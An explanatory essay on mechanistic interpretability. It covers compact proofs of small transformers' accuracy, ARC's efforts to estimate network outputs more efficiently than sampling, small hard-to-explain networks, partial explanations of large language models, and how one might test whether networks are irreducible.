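Researchers can measure how good an explanation is by trying to use it in a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks got 99.92% of all possible inputs right. The researchers then tried to prove, with as little computation as possible, that a network's accuracy was at least some percentage.

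Each network has a single attention layer, which computes a weighted average of information from the four positions. The researchers examined the weights and found that larger numbers get more attention. A 50 gets about 3.4 times as much as a 49, and about 41 times as much as a 47. The network then mostly copies the number with the most attention into its answer.

The most direct proof checks all 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million, without using any of this. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention computes an average. Suppose the input is 20, 35, 50, 10. The researchers prove that if the network always answers correctly when the 50 and the final 10 appear with only 20 or only 35, it also answers correctly when they appear with both. The proof therefore only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers. This reduces the number of cases from 64⁴ to the order of 64³, and the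 proof can reuse many intermediate results.

Even shorter proofs use more of the interpretation. For example, the attention a number receives hardly depends on the last number in the input, so a proof can cover many inputs at once by assuming the worst case among them.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% | About 1 billion |
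| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% | About 16,000 |
| Also group inputs by their worst cases | About 2 million | 70.2% | About 8,000 |
| Also simplify the attention weights | About 4 million | 67.5% | About 4,000 |

The last column measures how much the interpretation leaves unspecified, by counting the numbers still needed to specify the network's behavior if the assumptions about its structure were right. The first piece of understanding made the proof about four million times shorter, with a loss of less than five percentage points. The next made it only 16 times shorter, with a loss of 25 points.

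Much of that loss comes from combining worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose one part of a network contributes y to a score and another contributes −y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The total is always 0. But minimizing each part separately gives 0 and −10, which proves only that the total is at least −10. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the average effect of a shared variable from one part to the other before taking the minimum. Without this step, the 70.2% guarantee would have been 34.9%.

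A more accurate interpretation also gave better guarantees for proofs of the same length. For example, some proofs assume that attention depends on a single pattern in the weights. Among the 151 networks, these proofs generally gave higher guarantees where that pattern was more dominant.

Gross and colleagues could not explain the whole network. They found no way to check the copying step with less computation than multiplying out its matrices. They also tried replacing each of the matrices that determine attention with a simple approximation. The error in each approximation was small, and so was the resulting error in the product of the matrices. But they could not give a short reason why the errors did not build up, so the proof had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, and therefore guaranteed almost nothing. The researchers suspect that in many cases no short reason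 exists. If so, proofs like these will get worse as networks get deeper.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to test any mechanistic explanation, because the guarantee measures how accurate the explanation is and the length of the proof measures how simple it is. But random sampling is a strong alternative for finding out how accurate a network is. Running one of these networks on 10,000 random inputs would typically measure its accuracy to within 0.03 percentage points, and requires no understanding of how the network works.

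### Estimating an average without sampling

ARC uses random sampling as the standard its explanations must meet. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, given a suitable explanation of a network, a "mechanistic" algorithm can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling can with the same amount of computation. ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic", but roughly it means that the algorithm doesn't assume untested inputs behave like tested ones.

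For example, suppose a circuit has 100 binary inputs, but only the first ten affect its output. Given an explanation that includes this fact, the algorithm can find the exact average output by checking just 1,024 cases. If the output is 1 about half the time, an estimate from 1,024 random inputs would typically be off by 1.6 percentage points.

ARC applies the principle even to arbitrary programs that stop within a million steps. It would imply that we could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. But it does not guarantee a faster way to predict a single run, because the algorithm may use as much computation as sampling, which runs the network many times. An irreducible program could therefore satisfy the principle.

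In 2025, ARC reported progress on several simple cases, including networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives the full method for those networks. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network in which every neuron in one layer feeds into every neuron in the next.

A single neuron's average output can sometimes be calculated without simulating it. Many networks use neurons that output their total input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If that total follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the neuron's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from running the neuron on 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006. In a wide network with random weights, the totals in later layers still roughly follow a bell curve because each adds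 up many small contributions.

The algorithm starts with the distribution of the inputs and approximates how each layer changes it. It describes the distribution by its cumulants. The first two kinds are the averages and the covariances, which measure how neurons vary together, and the higher ones measure departures from a bell curve. Tracking more kinds of cumulant makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

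For a network with n neurons in each layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes about n²/ε² operations to get the typical error down to ε. Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes about n/ε², provided that ε is small enough and the neurons apply polynomial functions. In experiments with the more usual kind of neuron and 256 neurons per layer, the improvement depended heavily on depth:

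| Hidden layers | Best methods compared with sampling at equal cost |
|---|---|
| 2 | Squared error around 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | Squared error around 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once the method tracks four kinds of cumulant |

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method is often slower than sampling on an actual computer, because ARC has made no serious attempt to optimize it for hardware.

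The results for rare events may matter more. With enough computation for 5,695 random samples, sampling will usually miss an event that occurs once in 570,000 inputs and estimate its probability as zero. For events about that rare, the new method's typical error was under 30% of the true probability. If such estimates were good for a trained model, they would cover the rare failures that sampling misses.

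But training undermines the assumption the method relies on, because it can create complicated dependencies among particular neurons that the low-order cumulants don't capture. ARC hopes to handle these dependencies with extra information collected during training, but has not yet shown how.

### From ten weights to 432

ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks published in January 2026, shows that even networks this small can be hard to compress into a simple theory. ARC has spent the most time on those that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

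The smallest of these has ten weights and handles lists of two numbers. ARC's researchers divided the possible inputs into six regions. In each region, the network computes a weighted difference of the two numbers. In four regions, the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the weights are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network can be wrong only when the numbers are nearly equal. The researchers used this to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to do as well.

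ARC considers a network with 32 weights more or less understood too, and its estimates for that network roughly match sampling. The next network it studied closely has 432 weights and picks out the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers worked out roughly what five of its 16 neurons do. Several compute the largest number seen so far with one position left out. This is a sensible approach because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the maximum. But most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and the researchers could not turn their partial account into an accuracy estimate that competes with sampling.

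They did use the idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that gets 99% of cases right. So they had a short theory of how to do the task and a better network, but still could not fully explain the trained one.

The network with 432 weights is hundreds of times smaller than the one that learned modular addition, yet it is harder to explain. This is partly because ARC sets a stricter standard, which requires an account of the network's mistakes as well as its main method. But the example also suggests that size alone doesn't explain the difficulty. The network reads ten numbers and runs in a few thousand operations, so the length of the computation isn't what makes it hard to explain.

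### How much of a large model we can explain

Researchers studying large models usually aim for partial explanations. In one common method, they train a second network to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of features, with only a few of them active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognizable, such as a city or a grammatical role.

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers used a related method to build a substitute for the main computing layers of an 18-layer language model. The substitute chose the same next token as the original about half the time. To study a particular prompt, they added the missing part back as an error term, which reproduced the original output exactly but remained unexplained. When they applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model then in public use, they got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

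These two figures measure different things, and neither is the share of the model that people understand. Agreement on half of all tokens may come mostly from easy tokens. It would also be far too low to predict a long answer, because one wrong token can change everything that follows. Partial explanations may not be the best tool for narrow purposes either. Google DeepMind gave this kind of work lower priority in March 2025, and Hendrycks and Hiscott report that its features did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

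Finding the best explanation can also be a hard computational problem. Suppose we want the smallest set of components that still produces a model's answer to one prompt. A model with 1,000 components has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets. In 2024, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of this problem are intractable in the worst case, under standard assumptions, and that some remain so even if an approximate answer is enough.

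Less ambitious versions are easy. We can remove components one at a time, restoring any whose removal changes the answer, and stop when no single component can be removed without changing it. For 1,000 components, this takes at most about 500,000 runs of the model. The remaining set may be much larger than the smallest possible one, but it could still be a useful explanation.

Cryptography suggests a more serious obstacle. ARC points out that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. Analyzing a network's weights would be hopeless if they were scrambled this way. Nothing suggests that ordinary training does this, but the possibility is one reason ARC wants to record a network's structure as training creates it, instead of looking for it afterward. It also means that a simple theory can exist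 but be impossible to find, much as the factors of a time-lock puzzle are a shortcut that outsiders cannot use.

### What would count as evidence of irreducibility

Being unexplained and being irreducible don't imply each other, though people sometimes take the unexplained part of a network as a sign of irreducibility. Suppose a network has 1,000 layers, each of which carries out one step of rule 30. One sentence explains this network completely, but if rule 30 has no shortcut, we still cannot predict the network's output with much less work than running it.

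Suppose a network has memorized 10,000 random telephone numbers. No theory of its answers can be much shorter than the list, because general rules would explain almost none of them, but any answer can be predicted with a single lookup in the list.

Researchers can test whether immature methods are the reason parts of a network remain unexplained by trying those methods on networks they already understand. They could build networks from known algorithms, disguise the structure by mixing the neurons together, and give the weights to people who don't know the algorithms. If a method leaves as much unexplained in these networks as in an ordinary trained network, its failure on the ordinary one is little evidence that the network has no simple explanation. Researchers can also keep a network unchanged for years, like the one with 432 weights, and try new methods on it. If a later method explains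 what earlier ones could not, the limitation was in the earlier methods.

Evidence of irreducibility would have to come from how much computation prediction takes. Researchers could train a series of networks on longer and longer versions of a task, and look for the method that reproduces each network's output with the least computation. If a much shallower network could do it, and the saving grew with the length of the task, that would be a shortcut, even if no one could explain how it worked. If the computation required by the best known method kept growing in step with that of the original networks, despite years of attempts to improve it, the networks would be like rule 30, which has no known shortcut and no proof that none exists.
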